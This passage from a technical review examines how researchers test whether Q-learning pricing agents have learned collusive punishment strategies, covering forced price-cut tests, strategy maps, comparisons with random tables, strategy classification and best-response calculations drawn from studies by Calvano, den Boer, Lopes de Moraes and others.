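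Deeper cuts are less informative. An agent that drops from 1.776 to 1.428, the lowest price on the grid, earns only 0.3170 even while its rival still charges 1.776. Such a cut lowers the agent's profit whether or not the rival responds, so the drop in profit is not evidence of punishment.

#### Length

Calvano and colleagues also held one agent at the competitive price for five periods, and prices followed a similar course afterwards. Den Boer and colleagues want evaluators to study permanent price cuts and increases too. These tests are easy to run because, once one agent's price is fixed, a frozen rival's next price depends only on its own last price, so the rival settles into a repeating pattern within 15 periods. In the two-price game, an agent that charges D forever against win-stay lose-shift earns 0.3679 and 0.2229 in turn, for a total of 5.95, compared with 7.36 against an agent that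 always charges C.

#### Which agent

The two agents in a pair may have learned different rules, so the evaluator has to shock each of them. How a study counts the results also matters. Frick reports that 36 percent of one-period departures were unprofitable, but also describes that figure as a share of simulations. If it is a share of individual agents' departures, the share of pairs in which neither agent gains by departing could be well below 36 percent.

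#### The point in a price cycle

About a third of the 2020 sessions ended in a price cycle, where a fall in the rival's price may not be a response to the shock. Kasberger and colleagues found a clear example in a strategy they call win-shift-lose-shift. An agent following it charges the high price only if both agents charged the low price in the last period. Two such agents alternate between both charging the high price (C,C) and both charging the low price (D,D).

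Suppose both firms are about to charge C and the evaluator forces firm 1 to charge D. The prices are (D,C), then (D,D), then (C,C). Without the forced cut they would have been (C,C), (D,D), (C,C), so the cut changes only the first period, when firm 1 gains 0.0304, and firm 1 loses nothing afterwards. An evaluator who looks only at the first path could mistake firm 2's move to D for punishment and its return to C for forgiveness. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing each path with the undisturbed path from the same point in the cycle.

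Calvano and colleagues started a deviation at every point of a cycle and averaged the results so that each session counted once. Averaging removes scheduled price changes from the mean response. But it can also hide a single point in the cycle where a cut would be profitable, which is the point a firm would choose to undercut its rival.

### What the 2020 test found

Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price to the static best response. The rival then lowered its own price, and both agents gradually returned to their earlier prices. They report that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The low prices usually lasted five to seven periods, and the agent that cut its price lost an average of 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

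The online appendix gives somewhat lower shares for the same setting, 93.6 percent in one table and 91.6 percent in another. The results behind the earlier, higher figure cover only sessions in which both agents settled on the same constant price, which may explain the difference. A share of 92 to 94 percent probably summarizes all sessions better.

The appendix also reports responses to cuts of every size. The table below converts the appendix's average percentage changes into prices for sessions in which both agents had settled at 1.776.

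| Forced price | Same agent's price one period later | Rival's price one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

At these average prices, the agent that cut to 1.62 earns about 0.25 in the next period instead of 0.32. That loss alone, after discounting, is about twice the 0.031 the agent gained from the cut, and prices stay low for several more periods. This is good evidence that this particular cut is unprofitable.

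#### The overshooting argument

After one agent cuts its price from 1.776 to 1.74, a single step on the grid, both agents lower their prices by about five more steps. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and consider it a sign of punishment. They argue that if the two policies were simply a stable system returning to rest after a disturbance, prices would hardly move further away first. They add that the agent that made the cut must be anticipating the punishment, because it lowers its price again as soon as it regains control, even though its rival's last price was still high.

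The argument works against a smooth return, in which each period's prices are a little closer to the old ones, but a Q-table need not produce one. As Frick notes, Q-learning treats prices as an unordered set. A state one step from the agents' usual prices is therefore as distinct from them as a state nine steps away, and any prices can follow either state. Even agents with random tables return to their starting prices in most trials, as the next section explains.

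The table of responses also suggests a simpler description: at least on average, the agents go to about 1.55 after a cut of any size. A fixed penalty would produce this pattern, and so would a habit left over from early training, when the best price was 1.583, only one grid step above 1.55.

Calvano and colleagues offer one more sign of genuine collusion, a correlation of 0.76 between the rival's percentage price cut and the profit gain. Some of this correlation is probably arithmetic. The rival drops its price to about 1.52 in sessions that settled at 1.66, and to about 1.57 in sessions that settled at 1.93. Since the price after the drop is nearly the same, agents that start higher make a larger percentage cut, and their response looks harsher.

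#### Results in other markets

A forced price cut does not always trigger effective punishment. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave the market at random. The remaining agents lowered their prices by less than 1 percent after a forced cut, and the cut was unprofitable in only 43 to 45 percent of cases. The profit gain was still 0.57 to 0.58, so reporting only that figure would have hidden how weak the punishment was.

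| Variant | Profit gain Δ | Rival's price change | Cut unprofitable | Length of low prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.85 | −12.7% | 94% | 5.7 periods |
| Three firms | 0.64 | −7.8% | 88% | 11.7 periods |
| Three firms, more exploration and slower learning | 0.75 | −14.6% | 91% | 7.5 periods |
| Four firms | 0.56 | −8.0% | 90% | 18.4 periods |
| Largest random demand shocks | 0.70 | −12.7% | 84% | 5.7 periods |
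| Random entry and exit, more frequent | 0.58 | −0.6% | 43% | 9.6 periods |

In the two rows for three firms, the response was stronger and shorter with more exploration and slower learning, and the price cut was profitable less often. This is some evidence that the response is not only a result of poor training.

Calvano and colleagues used the test again in 2023 to compare exploration methods. Patient agents that had memory and had explored at random punished forced cuts. Agents with optimistic initialization and either no memory or a discount factor near zero also charged high prices, but they did not punish cuts. The impatient agents are the better check, since agents without memory could not have responded to a cut.

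### What averages can hide

The best-known figure from the 2020 experiment shows prices averaged over 1,000 sessions. Den Boer and colleagues object that an average drop and recovery does not show that most sessions followed that pattern, because the rival might not have responded at all in a substantial share of them. Calvano and colleagues also plotted the spread of prices in each period, but den Boer and colleagues reply that many kinds of zigzag path could produce the same spread. They ask for a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme and a count of the sessions that meet it.

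The objection was fair in 2022, but a later replication largely answers it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied the test to their 1,024 pairs and counted the outcomes pair by pair:

| Outcome after a forced cut to the static best response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's price falls | 1,013 | 98.9% |
| Both agents return to their original prices or cycle | 1,006 | 98.2% |
| The cut is unprofitable | 946 | 92.4% |

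At least 917 pairs, or 90 percent, showed all three outcomes, even if no pair missed more than one of them. The average pattern is therefore typical of individual pairs. Pairs took an average of 4.7 periods to return, and 618 returned within five.

The profits also agree with the 2020 results. On average, the cut earned an extra 0.035 in the period of the shock and cost 0.208 afterwards, for a net loss of 0.173, or about 2.7 percent of an agent's discounted profit at these prices. In the 78 pairs where the cut was profitable, the rival responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain. The cut was unprofitable in all five pairs retrained under the 2020 stopping rule.

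It is unclear why the rival's price fell by about 17 percent in the replication and 13 percent in the original. The training was different, but the two studies may also have measured the drop at different moments, one when the price was lowest and the other a single period after the shock. A study should state when it measures the drop.

Conjeaud and colleagues compare whole price paths instead of averaging them. They use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two series in time to find the best match. Two price wars of the same shape then count as similar even if one lasts three periods and the other six. They also take the useful precaution of showing untrained agents alongside the trained ones, but they run only ten instances per setting, too few to detect a pattern that occurs in, say, one session in twenty.

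*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and the 2020 experiment both concern one market and one learning rule, and other agents can behave quite differently in the same test. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), only two of 50 experiments showed a clear price drop after a deviation. In the other 48, the agents kept their prices rigid after a competitor changed its own, so punishment cannot be what keeps prices high in such a market.

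### Forced price rises

There is no obvious reason for a rule meant to deter undercutting to respond to a price rise, since the rise already lowers the agent's own profit and increases its rival's. An agent that raises its price from 1.776 to 1.925 loses about 0.06 in profit in that period, while its rival gains about 0.07.

Yet rivals respond to price rises much as they do to cuts. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars followed price rises. They also found agents that had settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's description of this second case, the price grid was lower and the agents punished increases toward the competitive price. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut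 its own from 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of 1,024 pairs, and both agents then returned to their original prices.

The 2020 experiment had already shown a milder version of this. Calvano and colleagues note in their appendix that punishment is harshest after large price cuts and less harsh after upward deviations.

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that punishing price rises is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes them. In a version of grim trigger for the full market, an agent charges 1.776 as long as both agents charged it last period, and the competitive price otherwise. It therefore responds to a rise to 1.925 exactly as it does to a cut to 1.62. Two such agents could be in equilibrium, and Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing price rises is admissible in equilibrium. But Calvano and colleagues admit that the behaviour seems puzzling. These agents learned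 by trial and error rather than being given a rule like grim trigger, and it is unclear what would have taught them to punish a rise.

The reply succeeds as a defence, because a response to price rises does not by itself refute punishment, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree. But such a response does weaken the original inference. If the agents charge low prices after any disturbance, a low price after a cut is not evidence that they learned to respond to cuts in particular. One could learn more by checking whether the agents were still revising their estimates for these states late in training, when their rivals had almost stopped pricing at random.

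The profit calculation holds despite this objection. An agent that cuts its price for one period and then returns to its old policy loses money in more than nine pairs out of ten, whatever the reason for the rival's response. Evidence about price rises is much more relevant to what the agents learned than to whether this cut is profitable.

### A pair that passes without being in equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of policies for the two-price game that produces the whole pattern even though the policies are not in equilibrium. Both firms normally charge the high price, C. Firm 1 plays CCDC, which charges the low price only after Firm 1 has undercut its rival. Firm 2 plays CDCC, which charges the low price only after its rival has undercut it.

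| Forced cut by | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total for the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | (D,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) | 6.67 |
| Firm 2 | (C,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) | 6.78 |

If the evaluator shocks firm 1, firm 2 lowers its price, both charge D for one period, and both return to C. The forced cut and the low price that follows earn firm 1 less than two periods at the high price would have if

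$$0.3679 + 0.2229\,\delta < 0.3375 + 0.3375\,\delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta > \frac{0.0304}{0.1146} \approx 0.2653.$$

Two agents that play win-stay lose-shift have the same threshold, because a shock to firm 1 produces the same prices. The two policies in the example differ from win-stay lose-shift only in the price they set after firm 2 alone has charged D, which never happens following a shock to firm 1.

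Shocking firm 2 shows the difference. Firm 1 keeps charging C, so the cut earns firm 2 an extra 0.0304 and costs it nothing. Firm 2 could even charge D forever, since firm 1 would never respond. Firm 2 is therefore not playing a best response, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

In the two-price game, shocking both firms is enough to test for Nash equilibrium. Take any two policies that rest at (C,C), with δ = 0.95. If a firm responds to a cut with C, its rival gains by cutting. If it responds with D, the best its rival can do after cutting is to earn 0.3679, then 0.2229, and then 0.3375 in every later period. The discounted total is less than the 6.75 the rival would earn by staying at C. So if neither firm gains from a one-period cut, neither can gain from any longer plan, and the two policies are in Nash equilibrium.

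The full market has many more possible deviations. When both agents charge 1.776, each can switch to 14 other prices, so there are 28 possible one-period shocks per pair, and an evaluator can easily run them all. But an agent could also plan several periods ahead, and there are 15⁵ = 759,375 price sequences for five periods alone. A longer plan can be profitable even if every one-period cut loses money, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable plans in nearly all their pairs.

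The counterexample therefore weakens the evidence less than den Boer and colleagues suggest. It shows that the price pattern alone cannot establish an equilibrium, even in an individual session, but not how often trained agents resemble CCDC and CDCC. Shocks to both agents would detect those that do.

### A minimum reporting standard

A study that uses the forced deviation test should report at least the following:

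- **Pairs:** how many pairs it tested, how it trained them, and how many ended in price cycles.
- **Shocks:** the results of every one-period price change, up and down, for each agent, and of some changes that last several periods or forever.
- **Cycles:** the result from each point in the cycle, measured against the undisturbed path from that point, with the most profitable cut shown separately.
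- **Responses:** the share of pairs in which the rival's price falls, the share in which prices return, the share in which neither agent gains from a cut, and the share that meets all three conditions.
- **Profits:** the gain in the period of the shock and the later loss, with their spread across pairs, and the number of periods included in the sum.
- **Comparison group:** the same test on untrained agents and on trained agents with memory but a discount factor near zero.
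- **Conclusion:** which departures the test found unprofitable, without extending the claim to departures it did not try.

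## Reading the learned policy directly

A forced price cut shows what two trained agents do from one starting point. But their frozen policies specify a price for each of the 225 states, so an evaluator can work out what the agents would do from every starting point.

### Turning two policies into a map

In any state, each policy gives one price, and the two prices together are the next state. Two frozen policies therefore form a map that leads from each state to exactly one other state, or back to itself. An evaluator can analyse the map in three steps:

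1. Start in any state, look up both agents' prices and move to the state they form.
2. Repeat until a state comes up for the second time, which must happen within 225 steps. The states from its first appearance to its second are the attractor.
3. Do this from all 225 states and group them by the attractor they lead to. Each group is the basin of its attractor.

The two-price game has only four states, so its maps fit in a table. The first letter of each state's label is firm 1's price and the second is firm 2's.

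| Both firms play | After CC, CD, DC, DD comes | Attractors, with basin size | States one step from CC, including CC | Does a single price cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | CC, CC, CC, CC | CC (4) | 4 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC, DD, DD, CC | CC (4) | 2 | No |
| Grim trigger | CC, DD, DD, DD | CC (1), DD (3) | 1 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | CC, DC, CD, DD | CC (1), CD and DC in turn (2), DD (1) | 1 | No |

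The number of attractors doesn't show whether a price cut is profitable. Always C and win-stay lose-shift each have a single attractor that every state leads to, but a price cut is profitable only against Always C.

The method needs a small change if demand is random and the agents observe it. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) adds the state of demand to each node, which gives 242 nodes, and draws an arrow from each node for every possible next state of demand. A node can then have several successors, so there may be no fixed cycle. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) looks for a set of nodes rather than a cycle. Once the agents enter this set, they never leave it, and they visit every node in it with positive probability.

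### One finding and two readings

Calvano and colleagues used such maps in 2020 because they had learned little from averaging the policies. The average over all sessions was almost flat, at fairly competitive prices. When they averaged only sessions with the same long-run prices, the result had a spike at those prices and much lower prices elsewhere, but no other recognizable pattern.

The maps were more regular. In 92 percent of sessions, every state led back to the long-run prices, and in 98 percent, fewer than three states failed to do so. In one session that Calvano and colleagues show in detail, the return took six steps on average and 18 at most, and a few states served as gateways. From any other state, both prices first moved toward low levels and then climbed. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents restart cooperation after a punishment phase, even when both have departed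 from the usual prices at the same time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found nearly the same thing in 2026 but drew the opposite conclusion. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs, or 89 percent, all 225 states lay in the basin of a single attractor. They call the return to the old prices over-determined. In these pairs, the agents return after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance because every state leads back to the same attractor, so the return is not evidence that either agent recognized a departure and responded to it.

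Prices returning to their earlier level after a cut is, on its own, poor evidence of punishment. But a single attractor isn't evidence against punishment, since two agents that play win-stay lose-shift also have one. Whether a cut is profitable depends on the prices the agents charge during the return and how long it takes.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* supports this distinction. Across 1,800 trained pairs, the share of states in the basin and the number of attractors hardly correlated with profit (0.14 and −0.13). Profits were higher when the path back to the attractor was longer (0.57), when more of the paths ran through a single gateway (0.67) and when fewer states led straight to the attractor (−0.67). Among the exact equilibria of a three-price game, however, the basin share correlated with profit at 0.83, so a feature that tracks profit well among equilibria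 can fail to do so among trained agents.

A punishment phase would be expected to produce a long path back through a gateway, but such a path could also have a more mundane explanation. If the agents' policies set fairly low prices in most of the states they rarely visit, many of those states will lead straight to a low-price attractor and few to a high-price one.

### A comparison with random tables

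Some return to the old prices would occur even if the policies had no structure. To measure how much, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random Q-values from the same range as the trained values. They forced price cuts on both the random and the trained pairs, in 5,120 trials for each group.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
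| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that return to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that end at a CI above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random pairs behave about as expected mathematically. A random map on 225 states has 3.4 attractors on average, and two states picked at random lead to the same attractor about two thirds of the time. A random pair therefore usually returns after a disturbance, so an evaluator learns very little from seeing one pair return.

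Training did change the maps, though. Of the trained pairs, 89 percent have a single attractor, compared with about 8 percent of random maps. The trained agents also return almost three times as fast after a disturbance, and more often to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this but call it calibration rather than deterrence, because the agents return regardless of what the disturbance was.

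The agents, however, start from the standard table, not a random one. Its greedy choice is always 1.583, so two untrained agents have a single attractor and reach it from any state in one step. By this comparison, training did not create the single attractor. The map usually still had only one after training, but the resting prices rose from a CI of about 0.24 to about 0.67.

A third comparison, shuffling each trained agent's 225 prices among the states, would help to separate these possibilities. Each agent would charge each price in as many states as before, but in different ones. If shuffled pairs also returned nearly every time, it would be because trained agents use few different prices. If they returned much less often, the returns would depend on how training had arranged the prices across states.

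### Reaction functions

A reaction function describes how an agent's price depends on its rival's last price. To extract it, the evaluator holds the agent's own last price at its long-run level and reads the 15 policy entries that differ only in the rival's last price. If the two agents have settled into a price cycle, each agent has one reaction function for each of its own prices in the cycle.

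Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the reaction functions of all 2,048 agents with the static best response to the rival's last price, a curve that rises steadily. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two curves always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always rises as the other falls. The correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Maps of the full policies looked "salt-and-pepper", with unrelated prices in neighbouring states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that, away from the usual prices, the policies have no best-response logic that could support a threat.

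This seems to be the wrong yardstick for a punishment rule. For an agent that plays the full-market version of grim trigger at 1.776, the reaction function is flat with a single spike at that price, the tenth of the 15. The rank correlation of such a curve with any steadily rising one is

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{280 \times 52.5}} \approx 0.12$$

A perfect grim trigger would therefore score below the average trained agent. An agent that charges 1.776 whenever its rival charged at least that much, and the same low price otherwise, would score 0.85. Both rules punish undercutting, so the score measures the shape of the punishment, not whether the agent punishes. Chica and colleagues likewise say that both grim trigger and "increasing policies" can sustain high prices through reward and punishment.

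The static best response also does not account for the future. A patient agent should choose its price partly for its effect on the rival's next price, so even a perfectly optimizing agent may depart from the static curve. The low correlation does show that most agents have not learned to respond less harshly to small price cuts than to large ones, which is unsurprising because the learning method treats prices as an unordered set. The average policy described in 2020, a spike surrounded by much lower prices, is closer to grim trigger's reaction function than to a rising curve.

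### Whether the table can hold a punishment rule

The absence of a punishment rule from a learned table with 225 states is evidence about learning only if a table that size can hold such a rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore wrote two punishment rules by hand into a table of the same size. The reactive rule charges the competitive price if the rival's last price was below a threshold, and the cooperative price otherwise. The grim rule adds that an agent whose own last price was competitive keeps charging that price. The agent's own last price records that punishment has begun, so an agent with one period of memory can punish forever.

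Both agents played against a scripted rival that dropped to the lowest price for five periods and then raised its price again. The reactive agent charged the low price for five periods and raised its price with the rival, while the grim agent never raised its price again. With only two prices, their rules are tit-for-tat and grim trigger, respectively.

The control shows that the agents have the capacity for such a rule, but not that Q-learning could find it by trial and error in a table of 3,375 cells. It therefore can't show that the agents missed a rule they could have learned. Smaller games give better evidence of this because the evaluator can recognize every rule the agents might learn in them.

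### Naming every strategy

In the two-price game, each agent has one of 16 strategies, and the evaluator can read it from the table. Den Boer and colleagues did this for 1,000 sessions with α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and β = 10⁻⁴.

| Both agents end with | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 41% |
| Grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Always D | 3.6% |
| Strategies that are not in equilibrium | 53% |

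Den Boer and colleagues take the last row as proof that Q-learners do not systematically learn to collude. That is fair if "systematically" means nearly always, but the 41 percent is hard to explain as an accident of training. In a separate count of single agents, 43 percent had learned win-stay lose-shift. If partners had learned it independently, both would have it in only about 18 percent of sessions, not 41. Partners evidently tend to learn the rule together, as one would expect of agents that learn to respond to each other.

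For the 53 percent figure, den Boer and colleagues count a pair as an equilibrium only if both agents play a best response in all four states. But when δ = 0.95, any two agents that charge C after (C,C) and D after a rival's cut are in Nash equilibrium at the high price. Four strategies fit that description, which makes 16 pairs, and only two pass the stricter test. The other 14, including a pair of tit-for-tat agents, fail only in states they would never reach by following their own rules. The 53 percent is therefore not the share of sessions in which an agent is missing a profitable price cut.

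### Why collusive rules appear late

While its rival explores, an agent has little reason to keep its price high, because much of what the rival does next is random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate how far exploration must fall before each rule can be an equilibrium.

Suppose that both agents charged C last period and the rival plays win-stay lose-shift, except that with probability ε it picks one of the two prices at random. It will then charge C with probability 1 − ε/2. The agent does better to charge C than D if

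$$\delta(1-\varepsilon)\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(R-P)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-S)\right] > \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(T-R)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(P-S)$$

The right-hand side is the extra profit from charging D now, and the left-hand side is the expected loss next period. The rival mostly returns to C only if the two prices matched. Charging C raises the chance of a match by 1 − ε, and the bracket is the value of a match. From the period after that, the agent's prospects are the same whether it charges C or D now.

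| Exploration ε | Gain from a cut now | Expected loss next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| 0.292 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Win-stay lose-shift can therefore be an equilibrium only when ε is below 0.292, which with β = 10⁻⁴ happens after period 12,308. For grim trigger, ε must be below 0.515, which happens after period 6,633. Before then, always D is the only equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of prices. If exploration is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both agents always to charge the price that is best against a rival that prices at random.

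The simulations follow this timetable. Almost no pair played win-stay lose-shift before period 12,308, and the share that did then rose until about period 40,000. Den Boer and colleagues use this to show that learning is inherently slow, but it is also evidence about what the agents learn, because they adopted the rule only once it became advantageous.

Yet the rule becoming an equilibrium is not enough for agents to find it. Pairs that start from always D first need both agents to try C at the same time, usually more than once. The chance of this in any period is ε²/4, or 2.1 percent at period 12,308 but only 0.008 percent at period 40,000. The opportunity thus begins when exploration has fallen far enough and ends when it has fallen too far. Slower fading makes it last longer:

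| β | Win-stay lose-shift possible from period | Sessions ending in win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 123 | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 16% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 46% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 55% |

More exploration generally raised prices in the full market, and here it makes collusive rules more common. However, the share of sessions that reach a collusive equilibrium levels off at 55 percent, even with further exploration.

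### Strategies in a slightly larger market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) classified the strategies of Q-learners in a market with six prices, from 0 to 5. Sixty buyers each purchase one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4, and firms tied at the lowest price share the sales. Firms have no costs. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner's competitive benchmark is 1. With two firms, each agent's policy has 36 entries.

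The most successful agents again use win-stay lose-shift, charging 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 last period, and 1 otherwise. At the high price, each firm earns 120 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 that period, 30 the next, and then 120 again, which at δ = 0.95 leaves it 25.5 worse off. The rule therefore deters the cut even though it raises current profit by 50 percent, compared with 9 percent in the two-price game.

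Across Werner's whole range of learning parameters, 34 percent of two-firm markets ended in some version of win-stay lose-shift. At the parameters that produced the best agent, the share was 39 percent. Another 39 percent had some other one-period punishment, 16 percent had a longer one, and none had grim trigger. The average price was 3.975. At these parameters β is about 10⁻⁸, so by the formula for random visits, exploration alone reaches each cell of the table more than 150,000 times. Too little exploration is therefore unlikely to explain these high prices.

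All 100 of the best two-firm agents had learned exactly the rule above, but this figure overstates how common the rule is. Werner ranked the agents partly by their expected profit across all states, including those that follow a departure, which favours forgiving rules over grim trigger. The 39 percent is a better guide to what training usually produces.

The results were less uniform with three firms. Over the whole range of parameters, 53 percent of markets ended at the competitive price. Among the 100 best agents, 37 percent played a version of win-stay lose-shift and 53 percent used longer punishments. Of these longer punishments, 81 percent occurred only once, each with its own path of prices after a deviation. An evaluator can verify that such a rule punishes price cuts, but would have trouble matching it to a known strategy.

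### Q-learners and people

Kasberger and colleagues also read their Q-learners' strategies from the Q-tables, before comparing them with those of human players. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. If both defect, each earns 25. They varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The table shows the agents' strategies at δ = 0.95 with one period of memory.

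| Strategy | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17% | 19% | 6% |
| Win-shift lose-shift | 2% | 9% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always D | 34% | 23% | 3% |
| Other | 28% | 18% | 10% |

The zero counts for grim trigger depend partly on how agents are classified. Some agents had exactly grim trigger's table but had settled into mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues count them as always D because that is how they behave. To know what an agent would do, an evaluator needs both its table and the state the pair has settled into.

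Win-shift lose-shift, the rule that makes two agents alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, is a clear training artifact, since either agent could defect in the cooperative round without being worse off later. Kasberger and colleagues suggest an explanation much like the coupled estimates of agents without memory. In their account, both agents begin by always defecting, their estimates for defecting fall, and at about the same time they both switch to cooperating after mutual defection.

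More exploration helps separate the artifact from the equilibrium rule. With rewards of 40 and 48 and patient agents, win-shift lose-shift became less common once exploration was extensive, while win-stay lose-shift kept spreading until it was the most common strategy. This may partly explain why win-stay lose-shift was more frequent in the two-price sessions of den Boer and colleagues, where agents explored each cell more often than in the table above. But exploration doesn't always favour cooperation. At a reward of 32, 92 percent of the agents that explored the most always defected, even though win-stay lose-shift was an equilibrium at that reward too.

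People cooperated using different strategies. In the games with high rewards and patient players, 83 to 95 percent of the human strategies were tit-for-tat or grim trigger, including versions with longer memory. People never used win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift. Kasberger and colleagues had to infer people's strategies from their play, since people have no table to read. Their method starts from a list of candidate strategies, assumes that each player follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and finds the mix that makes the observed choices most likely.

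The method was also tested on Q-learners, whose strategies were already known from their Q-tables. The frozen agents never make mistakes, so a few had to be forced, because otherwise "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat look identical against a cooperative partner. The estimates were mostly close to the true shares, but when many agents used strategies that were not on the method's list, it assigned some of them to strategies that were. At a reward of 32 and δ = 0.90, it estimated that 80 percent of agents always defected, when the actual share was 68 percent.

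## Computing whether any deviation would pay

Forcing price cuts one at a time can never rule out that some longer plan would raise profit. An evaluator who has both frozen policies can calculate the best plan. A frozen partner no longer learns or experiments, so finding the best plan against it is a single-agent problem in an unchanging environment, which dynamic programming solves exactly.

### The calculation

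Let f(s) be the price that the partner's frozen policy sets in state s. An agent that charges price a in that state knows that the next state will be (a, f(s)). The most it can earn from s onward is therefore

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\pi(a, f(s)) + \delta\, V(a, f(s))\big]$$

The agent's own frozen policy g earns

$$W(s) = \pi(g(s), f(s)) + \delta\, W(g(s), f(s))$$

The best-response gain is V(s) − W(s), usually given as a percentage of W(s). To find it, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

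1. Follow both policies to the attractor where the pair comes to rest.
2. Calculate W for every state by adding up the discounted profits along the path that starts there.
3. Use W as a first guess for V.
4. In each of the 225 states, try all 15 prices, add the current guess for the state that each one leads to, and keep the highest total as the new guess.
5. Repeat step 4 until the guesses stop changing.
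6. Compare V with W, first in the attractor and then in all states.
7. Swap the agents and start again.

Each round of step 4 shrinks the largest remaining error by at least 5 percent when δ = 0.95. About 300 rounds, or roughly a million small sums, bring it down to a few millionths. The result covers every strategy, including those with a longer memory than the partner's, because the partner responds only to last period's prices.

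If neither agent can gain by deviating in the attractor, the pair is in Nash equilibrium. If neither can gain by deviating in any state, the equilibrium is subgame perfect. Two agents that always charge the competitive price also pass both tests, and den Boer and colleagues point out that a small loss indicates near-equilibrium play, which need not be collusive.

The two-price pair in which firm 1 plays CCDC and firm 2 plays CDCC shows the calculation at work. Firm 1 never answers firm 2's cuts, so for firm 2 the guesses at (C,C) rise from 6.75 as follows:

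| Rounds | V at (C,C) | Gain over 6.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.780 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 6.809 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 6.994 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 7.311 | 8.3% |
| No limit | 7.358 | 9.0% |

After n rounds, V is the most firm 2 can earn by choosing freely for n periods and then returning to its old policy. The first row is therefore the forced deviation test with a single cut. In the last row, the cut is permanent and earns 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. The full gain is 20 times the one-period gain because firm 2 earns the same extra profit every period.

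### Why the usual prices are not enough

Game theorists often use a shortcut called the one-step deviation principle. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if the agent cannot gain in any state by changing its price once and then returning to the policy. One round of step 4 is enough to check this. But the check must cover every state, and an evaluator who checks only the states the agents normally visit can miss a profitable plan.

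Suppose there are three prices: 1.925, 1.66 and 1.4729. Agent A always charges 1.925. Agent B also charges 1.925, except after A has undercut it. B then charges 1.66 for one period and returns to 1.925, whatever A did in that period.

If A cuts its price to 1.66 once, it earns 0.4117. In the next period it returns to 1.925 while B charges 1.66, so A earns only 0.1999. The two periods are worth 0.602, less than the 0.658 A would get by staying at the usual price. A single cut to 1.4729 does even worse. So no one-step deviation from the usual prices pays.

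A's mistake is the price it charges in the state after the cut. With B at 1.66, A would earn 0.2966 instead of 0.1999 if it charged 1.4729. If A makes that correction too, the two periods are worth 0.693, and A can repeat the plan as soon as B has returned to 1.925. A's total then rises 5.4 percent, from 6.75 to 7.11.

The gain from any plan is the discounted sum of its one-step advantages:

$$V(s_0) - W(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t A_t, \qquad A_t = \pi(a_t, f(s_t)) + \delta\, W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t)$$

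Here a₀, a₁, … are the prices in the best plan, and each advantage A measures what one of those prices would add if the agent returned to its old policy immediately afterwards. In the example, the advantages alternate between −0.057 and +0.097. The first step would be a loss on its own. The plan is worthwhile only because of the second step, which takes place in a state that agent A never visits.

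### Half the sessions or almost none

The published results differ widely. Calvano and colleagues (2020) compared each trained policy with the best response to its rival and called the share of profit it missed the Q-loss. In 50.5 percent of sessions at their main setting, both agents played a best response in the states they reached, and the average Q-loss there was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the problem above for each of their 2,048 agents and found an average best-response gain of 17.5 percent.

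| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Pairs with both agents at a best response | 50.5% | 0.1% (one pair) |
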